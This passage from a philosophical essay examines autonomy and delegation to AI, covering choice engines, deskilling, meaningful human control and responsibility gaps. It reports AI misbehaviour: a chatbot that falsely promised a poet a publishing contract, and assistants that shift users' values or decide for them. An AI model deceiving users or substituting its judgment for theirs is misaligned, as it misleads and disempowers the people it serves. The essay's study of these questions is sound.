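A change of 2 percentiles can hardly improve a forecast that is typically wrong by 17.5, so predictive value does not seem to explain why so many more people accepted the model. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes both this result and that of the quiz experiment to a preference for authorship. This is plausible, though someone who changes a forecast by 2 percentiles contributes very little to it. Perhaps people want to be able to correct a forecast that looks absurd to them. Or perhaps they mind being shut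 out completely more than they mind having little influence, which would fit Scanlon's idea of symbolic value better than that of demonstrative value.

Someone who refuses to let a current AI system act for her may want to decide for herself, or she may distrust the system, as some participants in *Choose Your Agent* did. To tell these two motives apart, a researcher needs to know how well each person expects the AI to do, as Owens and colleagues knew what each participant thought of her partner.

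### People who do not have to work

*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, September 2026) reviews what psychologists, sociologists and economists have found about people without ordinary paid work. The four reviewers, who all work at the AI company Google DeepMind, wanted to know how people might fare if machines did most jobs.

Unemployed people usually do badly. In a study from Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers who lost their jobs when their plants closed had 79% higher mortality than they would otherwise have had in the year of the closure, and still 11% higher twenty years later. Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people in work, but their day-to-day mood is often about as good, perhaps because they have more time for things they enjoy. A study that measured only mood could therefore miss the harm.

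More than 90% of retirees in large American surveys are satisfied with their lives. In a study that followed people through retirement, well-being stayed roughly the same for about 70%, dipped and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%. The study found no group that became permanently worse off, but it included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring.

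Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the difference between unemployed people and retirees. By definition, unemployed people want work and cannot find it, while most retirees chose to stop. But 20% to 30% of retirees say that ill health, redundancy or having to care for someone forced them to retire. In several countries, they report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for income, health and former job.

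That comparison combines two things that matter separately in Jill's case, making the choice and getting what one wants. A woman who retires because she wants to has both, while a woman whose employer pushes her out when she would rather stay has neither. To find out what choosing adds, a researcher would need to study people who already wanted to retire when their employers dismissed them. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since someone who is miserable in retirement may be more inclined to remember it as forced.

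A study of mothers found that their well-being depended most on whether their situation matched their wishes, rather than on whether they had a job. Those who stayed at home but wanted to work fared worst, worse even than those who worked mainly for the money and would have preferred to be at home. Chan and colleagues treat this as evidence about agency. But a mother could be in the situation she wants without having had any say in it, so the study supports a desire theory of welfare at least as strongly as it supports the value of choosing.

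Social expectations explain part of the difference between retirees and the unemployed. In Germany, unemployed people became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement age and began to count as retired, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age. Both groups had lost the stigma of being fit for work and not working, though neither had regained the work they once wanted. That stigma resembles the judgment of incompetence that, for Scanlon, gives choice its symbolic value.

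Lottery winners can decide whether to work, which most unemployed people cannot. In American and Swedish studies, between 85% and 89% of winners kept working. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in the Swedish study to $7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time, and others cut their hours. This is evidence that people want a job for more than the pay and want more control over when they do it. We cannot tell from this how the same people would have felt if somebody had given them the same job and hours without asking.

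The review also describes people whose welfare was high but depended on someone else. Citizens of the Gulf states used to have easy access to secure, well-paid government jobs, and public employees in Arab countries still report being happier than private-sector employees. After the oil price collapsed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms and cut subsidies on necessities. They often repressed people who objected. Financially dependent spouses can be in a similar position. Women who divorce after the age of fifty see their standard of living fall by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, partly because many gave up years of work to raise children. A survey taken before the oil crash or the divorce might have detected no problem. Pettit would say that these people already lacked something because they depended on another's favour, and a welfarist can agree that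 they faced a serious risk.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected studies using their own judgment rather than a fixed procedure. They searched several databases, followed citations, looked for gaps and searched again. This suits a question that crosses so many fields, but reviewers with different interests might have given less prominence to choice and more to income or social norms. Nearly all the studies come from societies that expect adults to work. If that expectation faded, people might feel much less diminished by not having a job.

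### Autonomy as endorsement

Psychologists have studied the link between autonomy and well-being most extensively through self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. The theory holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relations with other people. In 2015, Beiwen Chen and colleagues surveyed just over a thousand young adults in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. Those who felt more autonomous reported greater well-being in all four countries, and the link was no weaker among people who said they cared less about autonomy. The second finding fits an objective list theory that includes autonomy better than it fits a desire theory, on which we would expect people to benefit more from something the more they want it.

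Experiments provide some evidence that choosing also has effects of its own. Erika Patall and two colleagues combined 41 studies in 2008 and found that people who had a choice were more interested in a task and put more effort into it. The effect on interest was larger for choices that made no difference to the task, such as pen colour, than for choices about the task itself. Predictive value cannot explain that, because the colour of a pen does not affect how well a person solves a puzzle. The effect was also larger when the comparison group was given very controlling instructions, so some of it may come from a dislike of being ordered about.

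Critics have questioned whether choosing matters equally to everyone. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported in 1999 that white American children worked hardest at puzzles they had picked themselves, while Asian American children worked hardest when they believed their mothers had picked them. Defenders of the theory reply that they use "autonomy" to mean endorsing what one does, whether or not one chose it. A child who trusts her mother and is glad to do the puzzle her mother picked is autonomous in this sense.

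The reply protects the theory but makes it less useful for Jill's question, because she could have this kind of autonomy, and meet Ronald Dworkin's endorsement condition, without having had any say in her job. A further weakness of the survey evidence is that researchers usually ask people in the same questionnaire how autonomous they feel and how well their lives are going, and a cheerful person may give cheerful answers to both.

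### When nobody is measurably worse off

The evidence on forced retirement and unemployment weakens the argument that good results will hide a loss of choice. People who lose control over something as important as their work often become less satisfied or fall ill, and anyone who asks them or checks their medical records can find out. An office that measured the graduates' satisfaction and health as well as job quality would probably notice if many resented their placements.

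But suppose the office follows them for twenty years and finds that those it placed are as healthy, cheerful and satisfied as those who chose. A hedonist would conclude that the people it placed lost nothing by not choosing. Griffin would say they lost some autonomy, which is part of a good life, and Darwall would say the office failed to respect them. All three could accept every figure in the study, so a larger sample would not bring them closer to agreement.

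The value people place on deciding for themselves does not settle the dispute either. The participants who bet on themselves when the odds were equal seem to have wanted more than the money, but a hedonist can say that they expected to enjoy winning through their own efforts. Even if they wanted control for its own sake, an opponent can reply that people want many things that do them no good.

The office might find a difference if it measured eudaimonic well-being, which includes purpose and personal growth. Chan and colleagues note that questionnaires on it often include questions about autonomy too. Graduates who had not chosen their jobs could score lower because of those questions alone. The office would then have detected their loss only because the questionnaire's designers had already decided that autonomy is part of living well.

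## When delegation to an automated system extends agency and when it replaces it

The employment office never asked the graduates whether they wanted it to choose for them. Someone who tells an AI agent to book her a flight, or asks a chatbot which career would suit her, chooses to delegate the decision. If she has good reasons, she may not lose anything the graduates lost.

### Why people hand decisions over

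Making people choose can override their wishes just as choosing for them can. In *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, Cass Sunstein (2017) argues that public and private institutions often do this, and that it may seriously harm people's autonomy. If a patient asks her doctor to pick between two treatments and the hospital insists, for her own good, that she pick one herself, it ignores the only preference she has expressed.

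People also have limited attention, and outsourcing decisions leaves them more time for other things. Sunstein's book *Choosing Not to Choose* defends default choices tailored to each person. Doerfler's *Affording Choice* illustrates the idea with a world in which Amazon selects your toilet paper, Netflix picks your films and OkCupid chooses your dates unless you overrule them. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who thought that civilisation advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. The case for delegation is weaker for dates than for toilet paper, because deciding whom to see is one of the things many people want the time for.

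Delegation can also let a person pursue aims she otherwise could not. A woman who can move only her eyes can write with a device that follows her gaze and predicts her next word. The device does much of the typing, but she decides what to tell her brother, and without it she could hardly write to him at all. In Sen's terms, it increases her agency freedom. A newer version might offer complete replies. If she is tired and typing the truth would take four minutes, she may accept "I'm fine, thanks" when she is not fine. Cosmos Institute distinguishes technologies that augment people from those that simulate their judgment by offering ready-made answers. This device can do both, so the type of technology alone does not determine whether it extends her agency.

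### Ulysses and Mill's slave

Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When the song starts he does beg, and they obey the earlier order. The crew acts against his wishes at that moment, but sailing safely past is still his doing because he chose the aim and the method and decided when the arrangement would end. That would not be true if the crew had tied him up on their own initiative.

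Doctors and lawyers use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which a person with bipolar disorder, for example, asks her doctors while she is well to treat her during a future manic episode even if she then refuses. This is more disputable than Homer's story because her refusal may be partly reasonable. She may have learned since signing that the drug makes her unable to work. Jill's instruction to her savings system to wait a week before selling in a crash raised the same doubt. A person can be the author of an act she resists at the time, but only if her earlier decision is more her own than the later one.

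Mill set a limit to such arrangements in *On Liberty*, where he wrote that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. Mill usually let adults do things that harmed only themselves, since a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable, or at least endurable, to him. But he argued that a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose.

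Refusing to enforce the contract seems to protect the man from himself, which Mill elsewhere forbids, but it is milder than banning the contract. The man can go on obeying his master if he likes, but he can't be legally forced to continue once he stops. Mill even doubted whether any commitments, apart from those about money, should be impossible to retract.

Ulysses lets other people act for him briefly, to serve an aim he keeps, while the slave lets someone else set his aims for the rest of his life. Most delegation to automated systems lies between these cases. If Jill tells an agent to get her to Lisbon by Friday, it carries out her decision when it buys the ticket. If she tells it to send her anywhere nice and it picks Porto, she is the author of the decision to let it choose, but hardly the author of the choice itself.

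Four tests help determine whether delegation extends or replaces a person's agency: whether she hands over means or ends, whether she understands the standard the system applies, whether she can still judge the result and take the task back, and how many other decisions she has handed over. None of them requires her to do the work herself.

The philosopher Carina Prunkl separates two kinds of loss of autonomy in *Human Autonomy at Risk?* (2024). She uses "authenticity" for whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are her own, and "agency", more narrowly than Sen does, for whether she has the freedom and opportunity to act on them. A feed that gradually changes what a user wants threatens her authenticity but leaves her free to act. A rule that the computer's decision is final doesn't change her values but stops her from acting on them. Prunkl therefore thinks no single remedy is enough.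 A cancel button helps a person who disagrees with the computer, but someone whose wishes the feed has already changed will see no reason to press it.

### Means and ends

When Jill asks a booking agent for the cheapest flight that reaches Lisbon by Friday afternoon, she has decided what she wants and the agent only has to find it. Few instructions are so complete. If she asks only for a way to get to Lisbon, the cheapest flight may leave at five in the morning, and a train might take two days but produce far less carbon. Whichever the agent books, it has weighed sleep, money and the climate on her behalf. It could ask her first, but answering would take some of the time she hoped to save.

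A career can also be a means to something else. Someone who works only to pay for her climbing trips could ask a system to find well-paid, undemanding work near mountains, and she would delegate little more than Jill does to the booking agent. But if Jill says only that she wants to do something useful, that could mean building flood defences or teaching children to read. Deciding which she means is part of deciding what to live for, so a system that picks hydrology for her has chosen part of her end.

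In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that this is a general problem for AI assistance. An assistant needs a task, a goal or a life plan to assist with, and people face many of their most important decisions before they have one. Ji draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she does not yet fully understand. Jill might start studying hydrology because she vaguely likes rivers, sit through two years of dull lectures, and discover on a field trip why she values the subject. In Ji's view, AI can shorten this process and present her with a future that looks coherent before she has had time to test it.

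The worry seems right about the moment when Jill chooses, but she could still do the testing afterwards. People have often entered their father's trade and come to understand its value only by practising it. It then matters whether the system leaves her time to find out and room to change her mind if the rivers disappoint her.

### The standard behind a recommendation

Jill needs to know what criterion the booking agent uses to rank flights, but not how its software works. If it ranks them by price, the first result is the cheapest flight, but if it ranks them by commission, the first result is the one that pays the firm most. A career system might rank jobs by predicted salary, reported satisfaction or how long people stay in them. People sometimes stay because they cannot afford to leave, so a system trained to find jobs that people keep could direct her to one she dislikes but can't afford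 to quit. If she thinks the system is measuring happiness, she has authorised a different choice from the one it makes.

Sunstein has proposed systems that would apply such standards deliberately for people's benefit. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he calls them choice engines. A person tells the engine about herself and what she wants, such as a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds, and it recommends what to buy.

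Sunstein's case for choice engines starts with the failures of measures that treat everybody alike. Calorie labels seem to have a greater effect on people with good self-control than on people who need help. An average improvement in diet may therefore hide that the labels mainly made those who need help feel ashamed. An engine could target its advice and counteract present bias, the tendency to neglect future costs. In a study Sunstein cites, car buyers paid only 16 to 39 cents more up front to save a dollar in later fuel costs. An engine might therefore recommend a car that costs $800 more but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years.

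How much freedom a choice engine leaves depends on its design. One engine might label three cars good, better and best. Another might add warnings and extra clicks before a person could buy a car it rates as bad, and a highly paternalistic one might block the purchase. Sunstein wants to preserve a high degree of freedom of choice. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that choice engines can respect people's autonomy and dignity while making up for their biases and lack of information. He also warns that an engine might choose badly because it has too little information about the individual, has biases of its own, or was designed to exploit its users.

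In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they will choose well. He accepts that a woman who follows an engine's advice may get a better car. But she has not weighed the options or asked herself what she cares about, and Mill thought people develop their judgment only by using it. After ten years of this, she could still reject any recommendation, but she would no longer have the judgment that makes rejecting one worthwhile. McCord describes a ratchet in which deferring to the engine becomes more sensible as it performs better, and her judgment falls further behind the more she defers.

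McCord also objects to the standard that Sunstein's choice engines aim at, which is what a person would choose if she were adequately informed and free of bias. McCord says that the engine will end up deciding whether a buyer's taste for fast cars that use a lot of fuel is a bias or a preference, and that the buyer will feel she is learning what she really wants when she is only coming to agree with the engine's model of her. On Pettit's account, her own preference would not be decisive if the engine acted on the choices of an idealised buyer.

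Sunstein has several replies. His engines could let people say what matters to them, show how the ranking changes when they change their answers, and offer either a short recommendation or all the details. If Jill can tell the engine that she likes fast cars and does not want it to argue, she still sets the standard for the choice. Salesmen and advertisements already influence which cars people choose, so the engines should be compared with those choices rather than with careful independent thought. And forcing her to study fuel economy to maintain her judgment would itself be paternalistic.

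These replies answer the complaint about standards better than the one about judgment, since an engine with adjustable settings is little help to someone who has forgotten how to set them. But McCord's ratchet is partly an empirical claim. As with Mill's muscles, people can exercise their judgment elsewhere, so the ratchet applies to a person's whole life only if judgment weakens generally when they stop using it on cars.

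### Judging the result and taking the task back

Jill can see from the booking agent's ticket where the plane goes and when it leaves. She may not notice that the agent missed a cheaper flight, but she could search for herself in half an hour, and a mistake will usually mean only lost money and an unpleasant morning. With a career, she may need years to find out whether the choice was good, and she never learns how the alternatives would have gone. She can resign from the hydrology post whenever she likes, but the longer she waits, the more outdated her training in bridge design will be.

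A person who delegates may also lose the ability to judge. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss domain-specific autonomy, which is self-government within a particular field of skill. It requires the competence to make informed judgments in that field and the ability to form one's own values there. A doctor could lose this autonomy in diagnosis while remaining as autonomous as before in the rest of her life.

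They give two reasons why AI may weaken competence. The first is that AI systems often fail without any sign that something is wrong. A damaged shovel looks and feels damaged, and radiologists learn to spot when a patient has breathed during a scan. But an AI system can give a wildly wrong answer with great confidence, so its user doesn't know when to stop relying on it and think. The second reason is deskilling, which means losing skills through disuse or never acquiring them.

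The best recent evidence of deskilling among experienced professionals comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Among about 1,400 patients examined without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of those seen in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% of those seen in the three months after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload might explain some of the fall.

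Experiments with learners can separate cause from coincidence. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. McCord cites this study but leaves out the result for the tutoring version, whose users did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

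In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to score much higher than those who had it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

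These studies cover a few months at most and measure performance after people have used AI. None tests whether people get worse at deciding what they want. A student who has learned less algebra may choose her university as thoughtfully as anyone else. Losing a skill matters for authorship mainly when someone needs that skill to supervise what she has delegated. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some losses are harmless. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she produces better software with help.

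Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned about values, because people may not notice when these change. They describe an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant biased for or against it. The bias affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% of participants detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a person must be able to become aware of a change in her values before she can judge whether it fits who she is. This is a sensible condition, though many changes that people absorb from friends and newspapers would also fail it.

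Buijsman and colleagues prefer arrangements in which a person still does the whole task, because someone who only corrects a machine gets little practice and soon stops paying attention. In one trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined each scan independently, and the hospital recalled a patient if either flagged the scan. The radiologist kept her skills, and the screening detected more cancers. Jill could do something similar by writing down her own choice of career and her reasons before she looks at the system's.

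### Drifting into a life

Jill loses little by letting an agent book one flight. But suppose it then picks her hotels and restaurants, chooses which cities she visits, reminds her which friends to see, and drafts the messages to them. She could have cancelled any of these arrangements, and she had a good reason for each. After ten years, she might be unable to say why she spends every summer in Portugal. Wall's distinction between choosing a life autonomously and living autonomously applies here, even though she never chose to hand everything over at once.

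The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed the general problem in "Big Decisions" (2006). She defines a big decision as one that changes who a person is, is hard or impossible to reverse, and leaves the person aware of the life they did not take. She mentions a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring like his friends. He then had a child, became boring, and was happy. His values had changed, so it is unclear whether to judge his choice by the old ones or the new ones.

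Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" to mean making a life-changing decision knowingly. People can also drift, taking small steps without noticing where they lead, or convert, when a new outlook takes hold of them without their choosing among live alternatives. Ji argues that AI can push people towards drifting or converting while they still appear to be opting. This is the illusion of opting. Suppose Jill sees a ranked list of careers, reads about three and accepts the top one. She had options and nobody forced her, but the ranking may have made one future seem realistic and the rest hardly worth considering. Ji stresses that what matters is how she enters that future. She might drift into an excellent life, in which case a survey of her welfare would not reveal a problem.

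Ji's cases show how hard the illusion is to identify. A security guard in Guangdong spent months discussing his poems with a chatbot, which promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan and named a place to sign it, but nobody came. He printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. The chatbot gave him false information, and explaining why that wronged him does not require a new theory. Ji's other example is a student who chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, but AI then transforms the entry-level jobs. That student misjudged the labour market, which students also did long before computers existed.

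The argument applies better to a system that predicts accurately but presents its prediction as though it settled the matter. If Jill learns that she has a 0.9 probability of being satisfied in hydrology, she learns about the person she may become, but she still has to decide whether she wants to become that person. Ji asks designers to admit such limits, to account for differences in users' money and support, and to keep alternatives open or repair the damage when a recommended path fails. Money matters because a poor graduate may have only one attempt, while a rich one can treat the recommendation as one opinion among many and start again at thirty.

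Drifting is also common without AI. If authorship required a deliberate choice at every turn, few people could claim authorship of their marriages or careers. A more modest requirement is that a person sometimes reviews where her small decisions have taken her and can still change course. An AI booking agent could help by giving her a yearly list of the decisions it had made for her, which she would be free to read or ignore.

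### Evidence from conversations with assistants

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI assistants encourage people to delegate too much. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each kind, one model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies by deducting points for specified faults.

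| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
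| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not for the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the assistant needs | 24.2% |

On important decisions, the typical assistant expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving these decisions to the user, averaging 59.5%, and xAI's scored lowest, at 17.8%. But Anthropic's models scored lowest on respecting unusual values, at 25.1%. An assistant may therefore refuse to choose Jill's job for her but still try to talk her out of what she wants from a job. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, so the scores do not describe today's assistants.

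The marking also depends on judgments that people dispute. When 468 people rated some of the same replies, o3 agreed moderately well with their average, and better than individual raters agreed with one another. This agreement cannot establish that the criteria are right. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that an assistant supports a person's agency by declining to make a major decision for her in a single exchange. Sunstein might answer that a stressed woman who asks for a decision has made a choice, and that refusing her is paternalistic. The users are also imaginary, so none of them took or turned down a job, and the benchmark cannot show whether a real person's next choice would have been her own.

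*Who's in Charge?* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, used automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The classifiers looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the assistant's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in one in 2,100, and for actions against the user's own values in one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in about one in 50 to one in 70. Although these proportions are small, assistants with many millions of users would produce a large number of such conversations.

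In some of the clearest cases, people asked Claude to write messages to a partner or relative and sent them as written. A few came back to say that they regretted it and that the message had not sounded like them. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that people had acted on distorted values or judgments, but stayed high when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Training an assistant to maximise immediate approval could therefore encourage people to give up more of their own judgment.

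This study comes closer to measuring authorship than the benchmark or the research on skills, because it examines whether people's conduct reflects their own values. But the classifiers had to infer those values from a conversation, which rarely showed what anyone did afterwards. Suppose Claude writes the same apology for two women, and each sends it to her sister. The first has thought about the quarrel for weeks and recognises in the draft exactly what she wanted to say. The second just wants to stop thinking about hers. Their conversations with Claude might be identical, and both sisters might be equally pleased to hear from them.

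## Control over delegated decisions and responsibility for them

If a woman sends her sister an apology that Claude wrote and it starts another quarrel, the sister will rightly blame her for sending it. Responsibility is harder to assign when several people and a system all contribute to a decision. Suppose Jill asks a bank for a loan to retrain for a new career. The bank's automated system recommends refusing her, a loan officer clicks "approve" on the recommendation, and Jill gets a refusal letter in his name. If she complains, the managers will tell her that a human made the decision.

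### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Many governments agreed that people should keep control of such weapons, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what this meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases one on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see a strong reason to help someone in the street and still be unable to go out, so the process that keeps him indoors doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed man fails the second condition because the process behind his actions isn't his own, even though it may respond to reasons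 very well.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derive two conditions for systems. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may legitimately hold that person to account for those effects.

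Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different, so a good record does not establish it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The bank's system could have a similar fault. Suppose the bank wants to refuse people who are unlikely to repay, and the system has learned to refuse anyone from Jill's village because many borrowers there defaulted after a flood. Most of those refusals may have been correct, but the system would refuse Jill however good her finances were, so in her case it does not track the bank's reason.

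Tracing can fail even if everybody is competent and honest. Suppose the developers know that the system relies heavily on where people live, but they don't feel answerable for its decisions because they assume the loan officer will catch any unfair refusals. The officer knows that customers will hold him to account, but he wrongly believes the system examines each applicant's finances in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation among programmers and military commanders and conclude that nobody satisfies the tracing condition. The bank could fix this by teaching the officer how the system works or by making someone who already understands it answer for its refusals.

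Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A bank could automate all its decisions on small loans and keep meaningful control over them if a manager understood the system, used it only for the kinds of application it handles well, and answered for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that if a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, a city can give it a separate lane, and people then control the car partly through the design of the road.

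### Running a system and setting its standards

The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons a system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it, because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad. By the same argument, a bank director who wants to refuse women could have meaningful control over a system that refuses them. That control would make the director responsible for the refusals, but it would not make them acceptable.

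*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a stricter view, which requires a system to track the reasons people ought to act on, not just the reasons that motivate whoever is in charge. Under this view, the sexist director would lack meaningful control. It rules out more bad systems, but people have to agree on which reasons are good before they can apply it.

The same paper distinguishes proximal reasons, which are close to the system's operation, from distal ones, which lie further back. A system can track proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. Suppose a manager tells the developers to keep defaults below 3%, and the system does so by refusing to lend to anyone in the village. It has followed his instruction exactly, but he gave that instruction because he wanted the bank to lend prudently to people who could use the money well, and Jill was a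 good customer for that purpose.

The loan officer might control how the system operates without being the author of any standard it applies. He can stop a letter, correct a wrong figure or switch the system off, but he did not set the 3% limit or decide that an applicant's village should count. This is normal, since judges apply statutes they would have voted against and referees don't write the offside rule. In those cases, though, somebody did decide on the rule. The manager chose the 3% limit, but the system picked up the rule about the village from old data, and perhaps nobody at the bank knows it exists. The bank would become the author of that rule only if someone with authority found out about it and decided it was a good one.

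### What an approval is worth

Suppose the officer accepted 98 of the system's last 100 recommendations. He might have studied every file and agreed with a good system, or he might accept whatever it recommends unless something startles him. The bank's auditors could find out by planting ten wrong recommendations in his next batch of files, such as a refusal based on a salary with a digit missing. If he accepts nine of the ten, he is accepting almost everything, right or wrong, so his earlier approvals were not judgments about the applicants.

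His approval adds little. Suppose 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong, and he accepts 90% of the wrong ones and 98% of all recommendations. Then about 4.6% of the recommendations he approves are wrong (0.05 × 0.9 ÷ 0.98), compared with 5% before his check. If he instead rejected 90% of the wrong ones and accepted correct recommendations as often as before, the share would fall to about 0.5%.

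Ten errors are a small test. An officer who catches four errors in ten over the long run would still catch one or none about one time in twenty. The auditors also have to plant errors that he could find from the information on his screen. If the screen shows only a name and a score, his failure reflects the limits of the screen more than his own, although he still lacks control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this point about operators whose only task is to press a button when a light goes on.

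The officer may reply that he has what Pettit calls virtual control, because he would step in if the system went wrong. The planted errors test this, and he stepped in once in ten times. A better reply is that the system judges credit more accurately than he does, so overruling it more often would only make things worse. He may be right, but then the managers cannot tell Jill that his judgment protected her. It would be more honest to replace his name on the letter with that of whoever decided to rely on the system.

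### Feeling in control

The officer may feel that he made the decision. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, studied how this feeling changes with automation. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft appeared in their path, avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it and engaging it. In different blocks of trials, participants did all three steps, entered and engaged a heading that the system had chosen, only pressed the button to engage it, or watched the system do everything.

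Berberian and colleagues measured the sense of agency in two ways. After each block, participants rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. After each trial, they estimated how long the aircraft had taken to report whether the manoeuvre had worked. People tend to perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is, which psychologists call intentional binding. Longer estimates therefore suggest a weaker sense of agency. With each step up in automation, the estimates got longer and the ratings fell. The average correlation between the two measures within participants was −0.84.

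The experiment was small, and automation made no significant difference to the estimates when the real delay was only three quarters of a second. The comparison with the fully automatic version is also imperfect, because participants in that version only watched, and they timed the interval from a light and a sound instead of from their own key press. Comparisons among the other versions avoid this problem because participants pressed the same button in all of them. When the system had chosen the heading, participants felt less responsible for the manoeuvre, even though they still engaged it themselves.

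The version in which participants only pressed the button most resembles the loan officer's job. These participants felt more strongly that they had caused the manoeuvre than people who just watched did, even though the system had chosen and entered the heading. An officer who clicks "approve" a hundred times a day may get a similar feeling from the clicking.

In that experiment, the feeling of control at least rose and fell with actual control. Later studies found other influences. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* reports that the feeling also varies with how reliable the assistance is. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* found that people felt more in control of an automated object if it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. In a 2015 experiment by Wen Wen, Atsushi Yamashita and Hajime Asama,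 people steered a dot towards a target while a computer ignored some of their wrong commands. Although the dot obeyed fewer of their commands, they felt more in control with this help because the dot did what they wanted.

People can feel in control when they aren't, because the feeling and the actual control depend on different things. The feeling seems to depend on cues such as pressing a button, seeing a prompt response and getting a good result. Actual control depends on what would have happened if the person had wanted something else, and she gets no evidence about that on a day when she and the system agree about everything. People can also have control without feeling it. Jill may have firm control over her savings during the months when she doesn't think about them.

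The feeling still matters in practice. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed the loss of this feeling as one reason operators struggle to take over when automation fails, as in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The feeling may also affect whether people accept responsibility. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people working with machines, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they ordered someone else to do something than when they did it themselves. If delegating to a system has the same effect, officers and managers may be slow to recognise that others can hold them to account, and the tracing condition requires them to recognise this.

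### Nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that we can fairly blame people for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. A machine that learns keeps changing after people start using it, so eventually neither its makers nor its users can predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame any of them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine.

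The usual reply is that responsibility can begin earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Fischer and Ravizza similarly think that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the outcome, even though she could not predict it. A bank that lets an unpredictable system decide who gets credit makes the same kind of choice.

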